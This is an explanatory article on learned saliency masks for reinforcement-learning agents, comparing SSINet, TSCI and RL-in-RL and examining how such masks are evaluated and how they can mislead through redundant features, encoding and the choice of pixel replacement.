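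Reinforcement learning was designed for this situation, so Yang and colleagues treat masking as a new reinforcement learning task. They use PPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. PPO requires computing how the decoder's weights affect the probability of an action, which can be done through the mask and the frozen policy. It uses the reward received, without computing how the action affects that reward. They also retrain the critic's last layer, since it used to predict rewards in the game and now has to predict rewards for masks.

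Each episode of this new task lasts one step, because Yang and colleagues reset the environment after every action. If the masked agent kept driving, it would soon be in a slightly different place from the original agent and see an image with many different pixels, so comparing their rewards would mean comparing different situations. Resetting avoids this problem but requires a simulator that can compute the rewards of two different actions from the same state. SSINet and TSCI need only a recording, so an engineer who has only a log of a real car's drives could use either of them, but would also have to build a model of the rewards to use RL-in-RL.

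### Looking further ahead

Yang and colleagues found that few steps in three Atari games brought a nonzero reward: 1.36 per cent in Pong, 3.59 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.37 per cent in Breakout. A game of Pong lasted about 1,634 steps on average, of which about 22 brought a nonzero reward.

When the next reward is zero whatever the agent does, every mask matches it, so the penalty favours an empty mask. Even when the agent loses a point in Pong, its last action rarely matters, because the ball has already passed the paddle. The one-step loss therefore provides very little training signal in such games. Yang and colleagues cite their masks for these games as evidence that the method copes with sparse rewards. The decoder may generalise from the few informative steps to the others, but the loss does not guarantee this.

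The K-step version compares the discounted sum of K rewards from two runs of the game that start in the same state. In one run, the frozen policy sees full images throughout. In the other, it sees the masked image for the first step and full images for the remaining K − 1 steps. If K reaches the end of the episode, the method compares whole returns. With K = 10 in Duckietown, the masks still marked the white lane lines, but further ahead of the car.

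A larger K lets the mask account for delayed consequences. If a ball will reach the paddle's edge in 15 steps, a 20-step comparison can detect that the agent moved the wrong way, but a 10-step comparison can't. A larger K also gives the agent time to recover. Suppose hiding a lane line makes the car steer slightly too far left. One step later the line is visible again, the policy steers back, and the two sums of rewards are nearly equal. The mask may then omit a line that the car uses at every step to stay on course. Hiding the line for ten steps in a row could put the car on the grass, but the K-step version doesn't hide anything for that long. Both papers have the agent act on masked images at every step only when they evaluate the finished masks.

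Adding rewards together can also hide differences in behaviour. In these experiments, Duckietown's reward combines terms for speed and lane position with a penalty for obstacles. A mask that makes the car drive more slowly but closer to the correct lane position could earn the same total as the original, and RL-in-RL would treat this as a perfect match.

### What counts as using a feature

The methods differ in what must stay the same when the mask hides the rest of the image, so they also differ in what it means for the agent to use a feature.

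| Method | What the mask has to preserve | When the agent sees masked images |
|---|---|---|
| SSINet | The action | Each recorded image, separately |
| TSCI | The action and the critic's prediction of future reward | Each recorded stack, with mismatches added over 64 steps |
| RL-in-RL | The next reward | One step |
| K-step RL-in-RL | The discounted sum of the next K rewards | The first of the K steps |

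*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates an agent's behaviour, meaning its actions, from the outcomes of that behaviour and from predictions of those outcomes, a distinction that fits this table well. Its method, SVERL, uses Shapley values to divide credit for each of the three among the features of a state. A feature's Shapley value is the average difference it makes over every order in which the agent could learn the features' values.

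In their example, a car reaches a junction where a road sign shows an arrow pointing right. The car follows arrows, and would choose at random without one. The arrow raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so it gets a credit of 0.5 for the behaviour. Both routes lead to the destination and are equally long. Each action loses 1 point and arrival earns 10, so the return is 8 by either route, and the arrow gets no credit for the outcome. At the next junction the arrow points left, and a right turn would take the car off the map. The expected return there is 9 with the arrow and 4 without it, so the arrow gets 5 points of credit for the outcome.

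An action-matching mask would keep the arrow at both junctions, but a reward-matching mask would drop it at the first, even though only the arrow made the car turn right there. The reward-matching mask would therefore be a wrong explanation of why the car turned right.

The strongest argument for action matching is that the mask preserves what needs explaining, which is the network's choice of actions. Reward shaped the network's weights during training, but the frozen network doesn't receive reward as an input. It maps images to actions, and anything that affects its actions does so through that mapping. Because the trained network chooses the actions, Yang and colleagues' objection that action matching explains only the network is less damaging than it sounds. They also concede that features found by action matching help users predict what the agent will do.

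The falling-balls example doesn't succeed either. Action matching trains the mask through a particular frozen network, and two networks that agree on the full image may disagree on a masked one. If the mask hides the left ball, the agent that was dodging it may stop moving right, while the agent going for the middle ball keeps moving. Matching each agent's actions would then produce different masks. The masks would have to be the same only if the two networks responded identically to every masked image, and in that case the networks would depend on the same features, even if they were trained on different rewards.

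The steering example is more convincing. It shows that action matching needs a tolerance, which SSINet sets only indirectly. Correcting the steering from 0.12 to 0.15 lowers SSINet's mismatch term by ½ × 0.03² = 0.00045. With α at 0.02 and the penalty summed over pixels, as in the formula, keeping a single pixel adds 0.02 to the loss, so the mask wouldn't keep even one to make this correction. If a program instead averaged the penalty over the mask's 19,200 pixels, the correction would offset the penalty for about 430 of them. So whether the mask includes details that only improve precision depends on how the penalty is scaled. An engineer who considers a steering difference of 0.03 unimportant could write that tolerance into the loss and still match actions.

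Reward matching is best suited to decisions such as which parts of the camera image must stay clear in rain, or which road markings a town has to repaint. These decisions depend on whether the car stays safe, so small differences in steering are irrelevant. Yang and colleagues describe the features found by reward matching as a "safety boundary", the elements that guarantee the expected performance. In Duckietown, their reward-matching masks mostly kept the right-hand white line, whereas action matching also kept the yellow centre line and the left-hand line. When they used reinforcement learning to train a version that matched actions instead of rewards, it also marked the yellow line, which suggests that the difference came from what was matched rather than from the training algorithm. Finding out whether the policy uses the yellow line would take experiments on the line itself.

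Reward matching keeps some misleading features. If the car brakes for a billboard and loses reward for slowing down, hiding the billboard raises the reward, so a mask that must match the original, lower reward has to keep the billboard visible. But a reward-matching mask can change while the policy stays the same. Suppose an operator deletes the speed term from the reward after training. Features that affect only the car's speed no longer affect the reward, so a newly trained mask would omit them, even though the frozen network still uses them. Because the mask depends on the reward as well as the policy, it can't serve on its own as a list of what the policy depends on.

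In Beechey and colleagues' scheme, TSCI's value term belongs in the remaining category, predictions. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), concluded that applying Shapley values to a value function explains it as a predictor but does not explain the agent's behaviour or performance. A mask that preserves the critic's estimate is open to the same criticism. Their definition of outcomes resembles K-step RL-in-RL with K set to the length of the episode. The agent acts on partial information in the state under study and on full information everywhere else, so that any change in return comes from that state alone. This supports Yang and colleagues' design as a way of isolating one decision, though both approaches have the weakness that the agent can recover afterwards.

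Redundant features remain a problem even when behaviour and outcomes are separated. SVERL's usual procedure fills in a hidden feature with values that occurred together with the visible ones. In the junction example, the right-pointing sign always shows 10 miles and the left-pointing sign always shows 2, so either the arrow or the distance is enough to predict the turn. SVERL gives each a credit of 0.25, even if the car never uses the distance. Beechey and colleagues accept this to avoid testing the policy on signs that don't exist.

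More recent work still explains actions and rewards separately. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes separate credits for the action's probability, the expected return and the predicted return. Zuo and colleagues, who match actions, suggest that future work combine their masks with information about the agent's long-term goals and future rewards. Yang and colleagues hope that the two kinds of matching will complement each other. The most useful features for an engineer to check may be those that appear in the action-matching mask but not in the reward-matching one. The agent may react to these features without any effect on its score, but the same reaction could do harm in another town or game.

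## What do the published scores for these masks show?

The papers on SSINet, TSCI and RL-in-RL show many pictures in which the mask covers what a person would look at, such as the ball or the lane lines. They also report how well the agent plays on masked images, how closely its actions match its original actions, how well a new agent learns from masked images, and how much the masks overlap areas that people marked as important.

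### Playing on masked images

The simplest test runs the frozen policy for whole episodes on masked images and compares its return with its return on full images. Shi and colleagues trained a driving policy on a Duckietown map called *empty*, then tested it with SSINet's masks on ten maps with different routes and scenery, for 15 episodes each. On nine of the ten maps, the average return was higher on masked images than on full ones. The exception was *S-turn-city*, which combines difficult bends with a busy background.

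For TSCI, Shi and colleagues divided the total reward on masked images by the total on full images, so 1 means that masking did not reduce the reward. This normalized return, averaged over seven episodes, was at least 1 in the Atari games they show.

"Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning" concludes from the Duckietown result that SSINet's masks retain the relevant information and filter out the rest. The scores support the first half of this claim, because a car that couldn't see the lane would soon leave it. The second half is harder to accept, because masking pixels that had no effect on the car's actions would leave the return unchanged, apart from chance. Chance could explain a small gain on one map, but it is unlikely to explain gains on nine out of ten. In a deterministic Atari game, the same actions from the same starting state always earn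 the same reward, so a normalized return above 1 means that the mask changed at least one action.

Better play on masked images is therefore evidence that the masked policy behaves differently from the policy it is meant to explain. For example, the mask may leave out a billboard that makes the car brake but appears in only a few of the recorded images. The return is then higher because the mask fails to show something the policy reacts to.

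The gain could also come from SSINet slightly darkening the pixels it keeps. Darker pixels could weaken the steering, which could improve the driving if the original car steers too sharply. The return can't distinguish this from the effect of hiding a distraction. It also doesn't measure how selective a mask is, since a mask that hides nothing would get a normalized return of exactly 1.

### Matching the actions

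Comparing the actions themselves is more direct. For SSINet, Shi and colleagues show short sequences of images in which the policy chooses almost the same actions with and without the mask. For TSCI, they ran each game twice from the same starting state, once on full images and once on masked ones. At each step they compared the two runs' action probabilities and the critic's estimates of future reward. They summed the mismatch, which TSCI's objective also minimises, without discounting later steps.

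Shi and colleagues then trained the same kind of network with two other objectives. One came from CXPlain, a method that uses Granger's idea to explain a model's output but ignores time. The other came from imitation learning, which trains the masked policy to give the original agent's action a high probability. Both alternatives trained on separate steps, while TSCI trained on whole episodes. They report smaller errors for TSCI than for either alternative, in graphs that average seven episodes.

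TSCI had an advantage on the total mismatch because its training minimises nearly the same quantity. The step-by-step errors are a fairer comparison, but they are hard to interpret late in an episode. Once the masked agent takes a different action, the two runs are in different situations, and later differences may reflect that rather than a poor mask. The paper's "state matching error" compares only the critic's estimates, so two very different positions with the same expected reward count as a match.

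The masks from all three objectives preserved the full return, even though their behaviour errors differed. The return test therefore can't distinguish masks that reproduce the agent's behaviour closely from those that reproduce it only loosely.

### Training a new agent on masked images

Shi and colleagues also trained new policies that could see only the pixels a given method kept. If a mask hides something essential to the game, the new policy should play worse. The table gives the average returns over five runs. They included SARFA, a perturbation method, only in the TSCI comparison.

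| Source of the masks | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCI | 2,903 | 2,517 | – |
| RL-in-RL | 2,802 | 2,561 | 738 |
| SSINet | 2,755 | 2,357 | 740 |
| SARFA | 2,369 | 2,085 | – |
| Perturbation saliency | 1,741 | 1,830 | 563 |
| Gradient saliency | 820 | 836 | 298 |

In Enduro, policies trained on SSINet's masks scored 58 per cent more than policies trained on perturbation maps and over three times as much as those trained on gradient maps. Among the learned masks, scores differ by at most 9 per cent in any game. The published tables don't report the spread between training runs, and returns in reinforcement learning often vary considerably, so these scores are a poor basis for ranking TSCI, RL-in-RL and SSINet. Yang and colleagues call RL-in-RL's scores comparable to SSINet's and say they didn't set out to "beat" action matching.

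The perturbation and gradient scores in Yang and colleagues' table match the SSINet paper's to two decimal places, and the TSCI paper gives the same numbers for Enduro and Seaquest without the decimals. Averages over five new training runs would almost never match this closely, so the later papers very probably reused the earlier results. If so, the evidence that the older methods perform poorly comes from one set of experiments rather than three.

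No independent group appears to have replicated these scores. Wenjie Shi, Gao Huang and Shiji Song co-wrote all three papers, so agreement between the papers isn't independent confirmation.

The tables also lack two scores that would help interpret the others. One is the return of a policy trained in the same way on full images, which would show how much masking lowers the return. The other is the return of a policy trained on randomly chosen pixels, with each mask keeping the same share of the image. A method that keeps more of the image has an easier task. A gradient map also isn't designed as a mask, so someone has to choose how large a pixel's gradient must be for it to stay visible, and that choice affects the result.

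Even with these controls, the retraining test would measure what the pixels contain, not what the original policy used. Suppose the original car brakes only for the lamp, and a faulty method produces masks that show only the siren's signal. Because the lamp and the siren always come on together, a new policy can learn to brake for the siren and earn the full return. The masks then get a perfect score even though they hide the lamp, the only signal the original car responds to.

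The mask's shape can convey information too. The decoder computes the mask from the full image, so it could, for example, brighten one corner of the mask whenever an obstacle is ahead. A new policy could then learn to brake when that corner is bright, without seeing the obstacle.

### Removing the important pixels and retraining

Researchers who study image classifiers have examined retraining more closely. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which tests how well a method ranks pixels. In every training and test image, they replaced a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour and kept the rest, the reverse of Shi and colleagues' test. They then trained a new classifier from random weights and measured its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

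A classifier may fail on an altered image merely because it has never seen anything like it, which is why they retrained. When they removed 90 per cent of the pixels at random from images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. After retraining on altered images, the same design reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained enough information for a fairly accurate classifier, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

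A good score in a test that keeps pixels doesn't necessarily mean that the method chose them well, since a random tenth of a photograph is enough for 63.53 per cent accuracy. Random selection may work less well on Atari images, because it could erase most of a small ball, but only a random control could show whether it does. When Hooker and colleagues included such a control, basic gradient maps and two other common methods did no better than the random ranking. Only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates clearly beat it.

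Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the model that produced the ranking. They argue that if accuracy falls anyway, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, because a new model couldn't find a substitute for them. This is stronger evidence than a test on kept pixels can provide, since success with the kept pixels shows only that some network can use them. But the test fails when features are redundant. If we remove the lamp from every image and retrain, the new car brakes for the siren and performs just as well, even if the original car used only the lamp. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until the last redundant feature is gone, and they remove pixels in several stages to look for a sudden drop.

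Later work found that ROAR also favours maps that are smooth or have spread-out high values. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps brought its score close to theirs. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo tested this on three image collections by blurring each map, or spreading its high values to neighbouring pixels, without using the image or the classifier. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that these operations can't add information about the classifier to the map. ROAR scores still improved in 76 of 81 comparisons for blurring and 74 of 81 for spreading.

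They give a two-pixel example of how this can happen. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the correct label is the value of the first. Depending on the model, a map ranks either the first or the second pixel higher. Replacing every map with one that ranks the first pixel higher erases all the information the maps contained about the models. But ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines the label, so the score improves.

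In photographs, the shape of the removed area alone has a large effect on accuracy. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a collection of bird pictures at random, without using a model to choose the area, and then retrained. Accuracy was 71 per cent when they removed scattered pixels but 28 per cent when they removed a single rectangle.

The same effect could have influenced the Atari results, though nobody appears to have checked. SSINet's masks keep connected areas that cover whole objects, while gradient maps tend to mark scattered pixels. A new policy may learn more easily from a complete car than from scattered parts of one, whichever pixels the original policy used. This difference in shape could explain some of the gap between 2,755 and 820 in Enduro. Comparing masks of equal area, with the gradient maps smoothed first, would show how much.

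### Insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion tests use the original network. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels from the full image in order of importance and records how quickly the network's confidence in its output falls. In an insertion test, the experimenter starts with a blank or heavily altered image, restores pixels in the same order and records how quickly the confidence returns. The usual score is the area under the confidence curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

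Deletion roughly tests whether the features in a mask are necessary, and insertion roughly tests whether they are sufficient. Under the either-signal rule, with both signals on, a mask that keeps only the lamp would score well on insertion, because the car brakes as soon as the lamp reappears. It would score badly on deletion, because the siren keeps the car braking after the lamp has gone. An engineer could tell from the disagreement between the two scores that the mask omits a substitute.

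Insertion and deletion don't retrain the network, so both face the problem that Hooker and colleagues identified. A steep fall in confidence may occur because a half-erased image is unlike those the network was trained on, and the network's behaviour on such images may mean little. Retraining avoids this problem but tests a different network. For finding what a policy uses, insertion and deletion seem preferable, because an experimenter can make the images less unusual by blurring pixels or filling them with plausible background, whereas no refinement of retraining would make it test the original policy.

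The SSINet, TSCI and RL-in-RL papers don't report insertion or deletion curves. Playing on masked images resembles a single point on an insertion curve, measured in reward instead of confidence. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) shows that a full insertion test is practical for game-playing agents. It compared methods including LIME and RISE, two popular perturbation methods. It left out deletion on the grounds that perturbation maps are themselves made by removing parts of the image, so the test would be too similar to the method. It also ran sanity checks on 1,000 states per game, randomizing the network's weights to see whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the network has learned. The benchmark covers perturbation maps, so it doesn't fill the gap for learned masks.

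More recent work still omits these tests for agents. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained image models to concentrate on regions that people had outlined or verified. Their image classifiers had a 39 per cent smaller area under the deletion curve than classifiers trained with a competing method, and a 35.3 per cent larger area under the insertion curve. They didn't run the tests on their reinforcement learning agents, arguing that frame-by-frame tests are less meaningful when an agent's output "may depend on future states". This isn't a convincing reason to avoid testing a policy, because even if the policy has learned to prepare for future states, it computes its action from images it has already received, and an experimenter can alter those images and record the new action probabilities.

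### Overlap with what people expect

Shi and colleagues also scored SSINet's masks against "true" features that they marked by hand in Duckietown images. They marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line, and treated everything else as background. The feature overlapping rate (FOR) is the share of the marked area that the mask keeps, and the background elimination rate (BER) is the share of the background that it removes.

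Suppose the lines cover 2,000 of the image's 19,200 pixels, and a mask keeps 1,500 of those line pixels along with 1,720 background pixels. FOR is then 1,500 / 2,000 = 0.75. The mask removes 15,480 of the 17,200 background pixels, so BER is 0.9. BER is high even though more than half of the mask's pixels are background, because the background is so large.

To relate these rates to driving, Shi and colleagues trained masks for the same car with different values of α. They averaged FOR and BER over ten random images and compared the averages with the return the car earned on masked images. The table lists the results for each of four maps as values they label R², the square of the correlation coefficient.

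| Measure of overlap | empty | corner | U-turn | zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOR | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| BER | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| FOR × BER | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

If the label is right, the correlation between FOR × BER and return ranges from 0.71 to 0.87, so the product accounts for half to three quarters of the variation in return. Shi and colleagues conclude that the car drives well only when the mask both keeps the lines and removes the background. But the strength of the relation depends on how the score combines these two aims. The standard F1 score, which balances the share of the lines that the mask covers against the share of the mask that consists of lines, was almost unrelated to return on two of the maps. Ten images are also a small sample for characterising a mask.

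The larger problem is that FOR and BER measure how well a mask matches human expectations about the task. Shi and colleagues chose the two lines as the "true" features because the reward depends on lane position and because human drivers use them, and they describe the marked features as similar to what humans expect. If a car steers by a row of buildings, a faithful mask would mark the buildings and get a FOR of zero. A mask that copied the hand-drawn lines would get perfect scores whatever the policy used. RL-in-RL's masks would also score lower for leaving out the yellow centre line, whether or not the car needs it.

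Shi and colleagues use the same rates to explain why a car trained with PPO drove better than cars trained with SAC or TD3. The masks for SAC and TD3 included nearly all of the lines but also a lot of background, so the researchers attribute the poorer driving to the background. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the three cars were trained with different algorithms and may differ in many other ways. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the background and seeing whether the cars' steering changes.

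FOR and BER measure alignment, the overlap between a model's attention and annotated regions. Hundal and colleagues distinguish this from faithfulness, and also provide some evidence on whether more overlap improves play. In four environments based on the shooting game Doom, they trained agents with an extra term that encouraged attention to the annotated regions. Overlap was clearly higher than with ordinary training, but the increase in average return wasn't statistically significant. However, they calculated attention from the critic's estimate of future reward, not from the agents' actions.

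## Can a mask preserve the action and still name the wrong cause?

A mask can reproduce every action and keep very few pixels, yet still misidentify what the policy uses. SSINet's loss penalizes changes in the action and each pixel the mask keeps. Two masks that change the action equally and keep the same number of pixels therefore get the same loss, even if only one of them shows why the policy acted. For policies with only two or three inputs, we can work out by hand the mask that minimizes this loss and compare it with the policy's actual rule.

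### Redundant pixels

Suppose a policy's action is the larger of two pixel values, and both pixels are 1. With α at 0.04, the loss is ½(max(m₁, m₂) − 1)² + 0.04(m₁ + m₂).

| Mask (first pixel, second pixel) | Action on masked image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0 | 0.96 | 0.0392 |
| 0, 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.0392 |
| 0.96, 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.0776 |
| 0.92, 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.0768 |

The two best masks tie, and each drops a pixel that the policy responds to. Raising either pixel from 1 to 1.5 would raise the action to 1.5. The best mask that treats the pixels equally sets both values to 0.92 and has almost twice the loss. Lowering α doesn't help, because keeping the second pixel always adds to the penalty and never preserves the action any better. TSCI has the same problem, since its objective limits only the effect of what the mask leaves out.

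This also happens in trained image classifiers. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region of an image that preserves a network's output. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested it on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the prediction. The method tended to select one patch, although the two contributed equally.

Training on many states provides some protection. If the first pixel is brighter in some images and the second is brighter in others, the masks will keep different pixels in different images. An engineer who looks at enough masks will see both pixels.

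The shared encoder can also help. Suppose it passes on the larger value but not which pixel had that value. The decoder must produce the same mask for the images (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). Keeping both pixels at 0.92 gives an average loss of about 0.08, while keeping only one gives at least 0.20, so the best mask keeps both.

Neither protection works if the two pixels always have the same value, like the lamp and the siren. An engineer could still train the decoder several times from different random starting weights, since the mask may keep a different pixel each time. A feature that appears in only some of the masks probably has a substitute.

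### Sufficient but unnecessary features

A mask can also keep a feature that made no difference to the original decision. Consider a policy that turns left if the left half of the image is brighter than the right. The left half contains a ball with a brightness of 5 and background with a brightness of 1. The right half has a brightness of 3. The policy compares 6 with 3 and turns left.

If a mask keeps only the left background and blacks out everything else, the policy compares 1 with 0 and still turns left, so the background passes the test for sufficiency. But if we remove only the background from the full image, the policy compares 5 with 3 and still turns left. If we remove only the ball, it compares 1 with 3 and turns right. The left turn in the full image therefore depends on the ball, which the mask blacks out.

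The mask preserves the action because it also hides the right half of the image, which held the only reason to turn right. With that half black, any trace of light on the left is enough to make the policy turn left. A faint trace of background does this as well as a faint trace of the ball, so the sparsity penalty doesn't favour the ball.

The best defence is to match a graded output instead of the decision alone. Suppose the policy outputs the difference in brightness, which is 3 for the full image. The background alone gives 1, so keeping only the background gives a loss of 2.04. Keeping only the ball, at a mask value of about 0.6, gives 5 × 0.6 = 3 and a loss of only 0.024, so the best mask now keeps the ball and drops the background.

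SSINet matches graded outputs, but Shi and colleagues compare them after a softmax (for discrete actions) or tanh (for continuous ones), which squeezes them into a fixed range. If the policy multiplies the difference by ten before a softmax, the probability of turning left is above 0.9999 for both the full image and the background alone. When a policy is this confident, training the mask to match its outputs therefore barely favors the ball over the background. Comparing the outputs before the softmax or tanh, as Greydanus and colleagues do for their perturbation maps, would preserve the distinction between the two images.

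Even with a graded output, the mask drops the right half, although the policy compares the two halves. A stricter definition of sufficiency would include it. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) uses explanations that guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. If each of the three areas can have any brightness from 0 to 10, the ball alone doesn't guarantee a left turn, because the right half could be brighter. The ball and the right half are the only pair that does, since 5 is more than 3 whatever the background contributes.

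This definition specifies the right comparison, but applying it means checking every combination of values, including combinations that never occur in practice. The paper also warns that exact attributions can require a lot of computation, and a camera image with 57,600 numbers is far harder to check than a short table of features. The definition also doesn't remove redundancy. In the two-pixel example, if 1 is the highest possible value, either pixel alone guarantees the action, and an engineer would have to list all the minimal explanations to find both.

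### Masks that encode the answer

A mask's choice of pixels can convey the action even when the pixels themselves are uninformative, as with the mask in the previous section that signals an obstacle by brightening a corner. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in methods that jointly train a selector network, which chooses which features to keep, and a predictor network, which must infer the correct label from those features.

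L2X, one of these methods, reached 96.0 per cent accuracy on images of handwritten digits while keeping only one pixel of each image, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network given the whole image. One pixel can't contain enough information to distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had in effect classified the digit and encoded the result in the position of the pixel it kept, and the predictor had learned to decode that position.

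Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favors masks that encode the label. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution keeps at most one feature. The penalty on mask size makes the problem worse, because encoding the label takes fewer pixels than showing the evidence for it.

They identify a related failure involving what they call control flow features, which determine which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, indicates whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of dying. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the appropriate image, then omit the troponin result from the explanation. The predictor can recover the relevant information from which image it receives, but a person reading the explanation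 would not learn that troponin mattered.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature is kept or removed by a coin toss. Because the pattern of missing features is random, it carries no information about the label, so the evaluator learns to rely on the visible values. When given only the single pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X identified 11.4 per cent of the digits, barely better than guessing.

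The proposed remedy, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on randomly masked inputs, so the predictor can't learn a code from the selector. On the digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8 per cent according to its own predictor and 86.7 per cent according to EVAL-X. On three artificial datasets with a known control flow feature, REAL-X always kept that feature, while L2X kept it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. Two radiologists also ranked REAL-X's explanations best on 50 chest X-rays, with an average rank of 1.08 out of four. Their ranking shows that the selected areas were useful for a diagnosis, but it doesn't show what a network used.

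Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Suppose an explanation keeps the features v, which have the values a. The explanation encodes if

P(label | v has values a, and the explanation chose v) ≠ P(label | v has values a)

for some set of explanations that occurs with positive probability. In other words, knowing that the explanation chose these features provides information about the label beyond what their values provide. In their example, an explanation of a diagnosis keeps the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither fact is medically relevant, but anyone who knows the rule can read off the diagnosis.

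Puli and colleagues tested several ways of scoring explanations on images made of four patches, where a colour determined whether the upper or the lower animal picture set the label. The full explanation keeps the colour and the relevant picture, while an encoding explanation keeps only the relevant picture. ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test from the previous section, gave both the same score. EVAL-X scored the full explanation highest, at −0.34, but it scored the encoding explanation (−0.41) above one that always kept the lower picture and so encoded nothing (−0.61). STRIPE-X, the score Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of features. It scored the encoding explanation lowest, at −0.87, compared with −0.61 for the fixed picture and −0.38 for the full explanation.

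They also found that REAL-X can encode. When allowed only one patch, it kept the relevant picture and dropped the colour throughout the dataset. In Jethani and colleagues' experiments, REAL-X could keep any number of features, subject to a penalty, and it included the control flow feature. The difference suggests that encoding becomes more likely when an explanation has to be smaller than the set of features that matter. This is a concern when ranking features by raising α, because high values of α make masks very small.

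### Does freezing the policy prevent encoding?

SSINet's policy serves as the predictor, but it never trains on masked images. A code like L2X's, in which an arbitrary pixel position stands for "brake", would therefore fail unless the policy already braked in response to that pixel. This is a substantial protection, and the 96 per cent result doesn't carry over directly. However, REAL-X's predictor doesn't learn from the selector's choices either, so separate training alone doesn't rule out encoding.

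A mask can encode the left-or-right policy's decision without any change to the policy. Suppose both halves of the image always contain an identical patch of background, and the mask keeps only the patch on the side the policy turns towards. The frozen policy still makes the correct decision every time, because it turns towards whichever side is brighter. The kept patch looks the same in every image, so only its position reveals the decision. This meets Puli and colleagues' definition if we use the policy's actions as the labels, which they recommend when the aim is to explain a model.

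Matching a graded output penalizes this particular code, because a background patch can't reproduce the right difference in brightness, but it introduces another. The best mask value for the ball was about 0.6 because the hidden right half had a brightness of 3. If the right half's brightness were 2, the best value would be about 0.8, and if it were 4, about 0.4. The decoder adjusts the ball's brightness to make up for the hidden half. An engineer might conclude that the ball matters less in some images than in others, when the policy gives it the same weight in all of them. Puli and colleagues define encoding for masks that either keep or drop a feature, but here too, information about the right half reaches the policy indirectly, through the ball's mask value.

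Freezing also only partly protects control flow features. Suppose the car follows the left lane line when a street lamp is on and the right line when it is off. When the lamp is on, the mask has to keep both the lamp and the left line, because the frozen policy would otherwise try to follow the right line. When the lamp is off, the mask can drop the lamp and keep only the right line, because a blacked-out lamp looks like one that is off. The lamp would then be missing from every mask made while it was off, even though the policy's choice of line always depends on it.

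Shi and colleagues say that reusing the agent's encoder greatly reduces the risk of overfitting and keeps the mask compatible with the agent. But reusing the encoder can't prevent encoding, because the encoder passes the decoder all the information the policy uses to choose its action.

Training on many states doesn't prevent it either. A large dataset makes it harder for the decoder to memorise a special pattern for each image, but L2X's code still worked on new images. L2X learned that code from 60,000 images, more than the 50,000 states SSINet uses.

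SSINet's published masks mostly cover lane lines, players and balls, which we wouldn't expect from an arbitrary position code. But they could omit a control flow feature and still look normal. An engineer could test for this by training an EVAL-X network to predict the policy's recorded actions from randomly masked images, then giving it SSINet's masks. Shi and colleagues don't report such a test. The test would miss some errors, because EVAL-X, like a newly trained policy, can use the siren to predict the braking of a car that responds only to the lamp.

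### What should replace the hidden pixels?

Each of these examples depends on what replaces the hidden pixels in the policy's input. Using a default value such as black also produces images unlike those in the training data. Jethani and colleagues note this problem in methods that keep the original model.

Shi and colleagues' TSCI paper says that a good replacement removes information without adding any. Black doesn't meet this standard in the left-or-right example, because it adds the information that the right half is as dark as possible. Their SSINet paper criticises grey squares on the grounds that a constant colour introduces unwanted information, but multiplying an image by a mask also fills the hidden areas with a constant colour.

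The main alternatives are blurring the hidden areas and inpainting them, which means filling them with plausible content from a second model. The table shows how each affects the left-or-right policy, assuming that blurring spreads light within each half without changing the half's total, and that inpainting replaces the ball with background of brightness 1 and gives the right half its usual brightness of 3.

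| Replacement | Left and right brightness when only the left background is kept | Decision | What the mask must keep to preserve the left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 and 0 | Left | A trace of anything on the left |
| Blur | 6 and 3 | Left | Nothing |
| Inpainting | 2 and 3 | Right | The ball |

Blurring removes no information that this policy uses, so an empty mask preserves the decision. Blurring is better suited to policies that depend on sharp edges or exact positions. Shi and colleagues also object that blurring fails to capture a feature's shape and produces coarse maps, but this objection concerns readability rather than faithfulness.

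Inpainting gives the right answer in this example because it shows what the policy would have done without the ball. However, the inpainting model may restore what the mask removed. If the mask hides the ball but keeps its shadow, a good inpainting model might paint the ball back in, and the shadow would then appear to explain the turn. The result also depends on the model's training scenes and on which of many plausible fillings it generates, so an engineer should average the policy's output over several fillings. Inpainting would be the obvious choice for testing a specific object, such as a billboard, but running it at every step of mask training would take a lot of computation.

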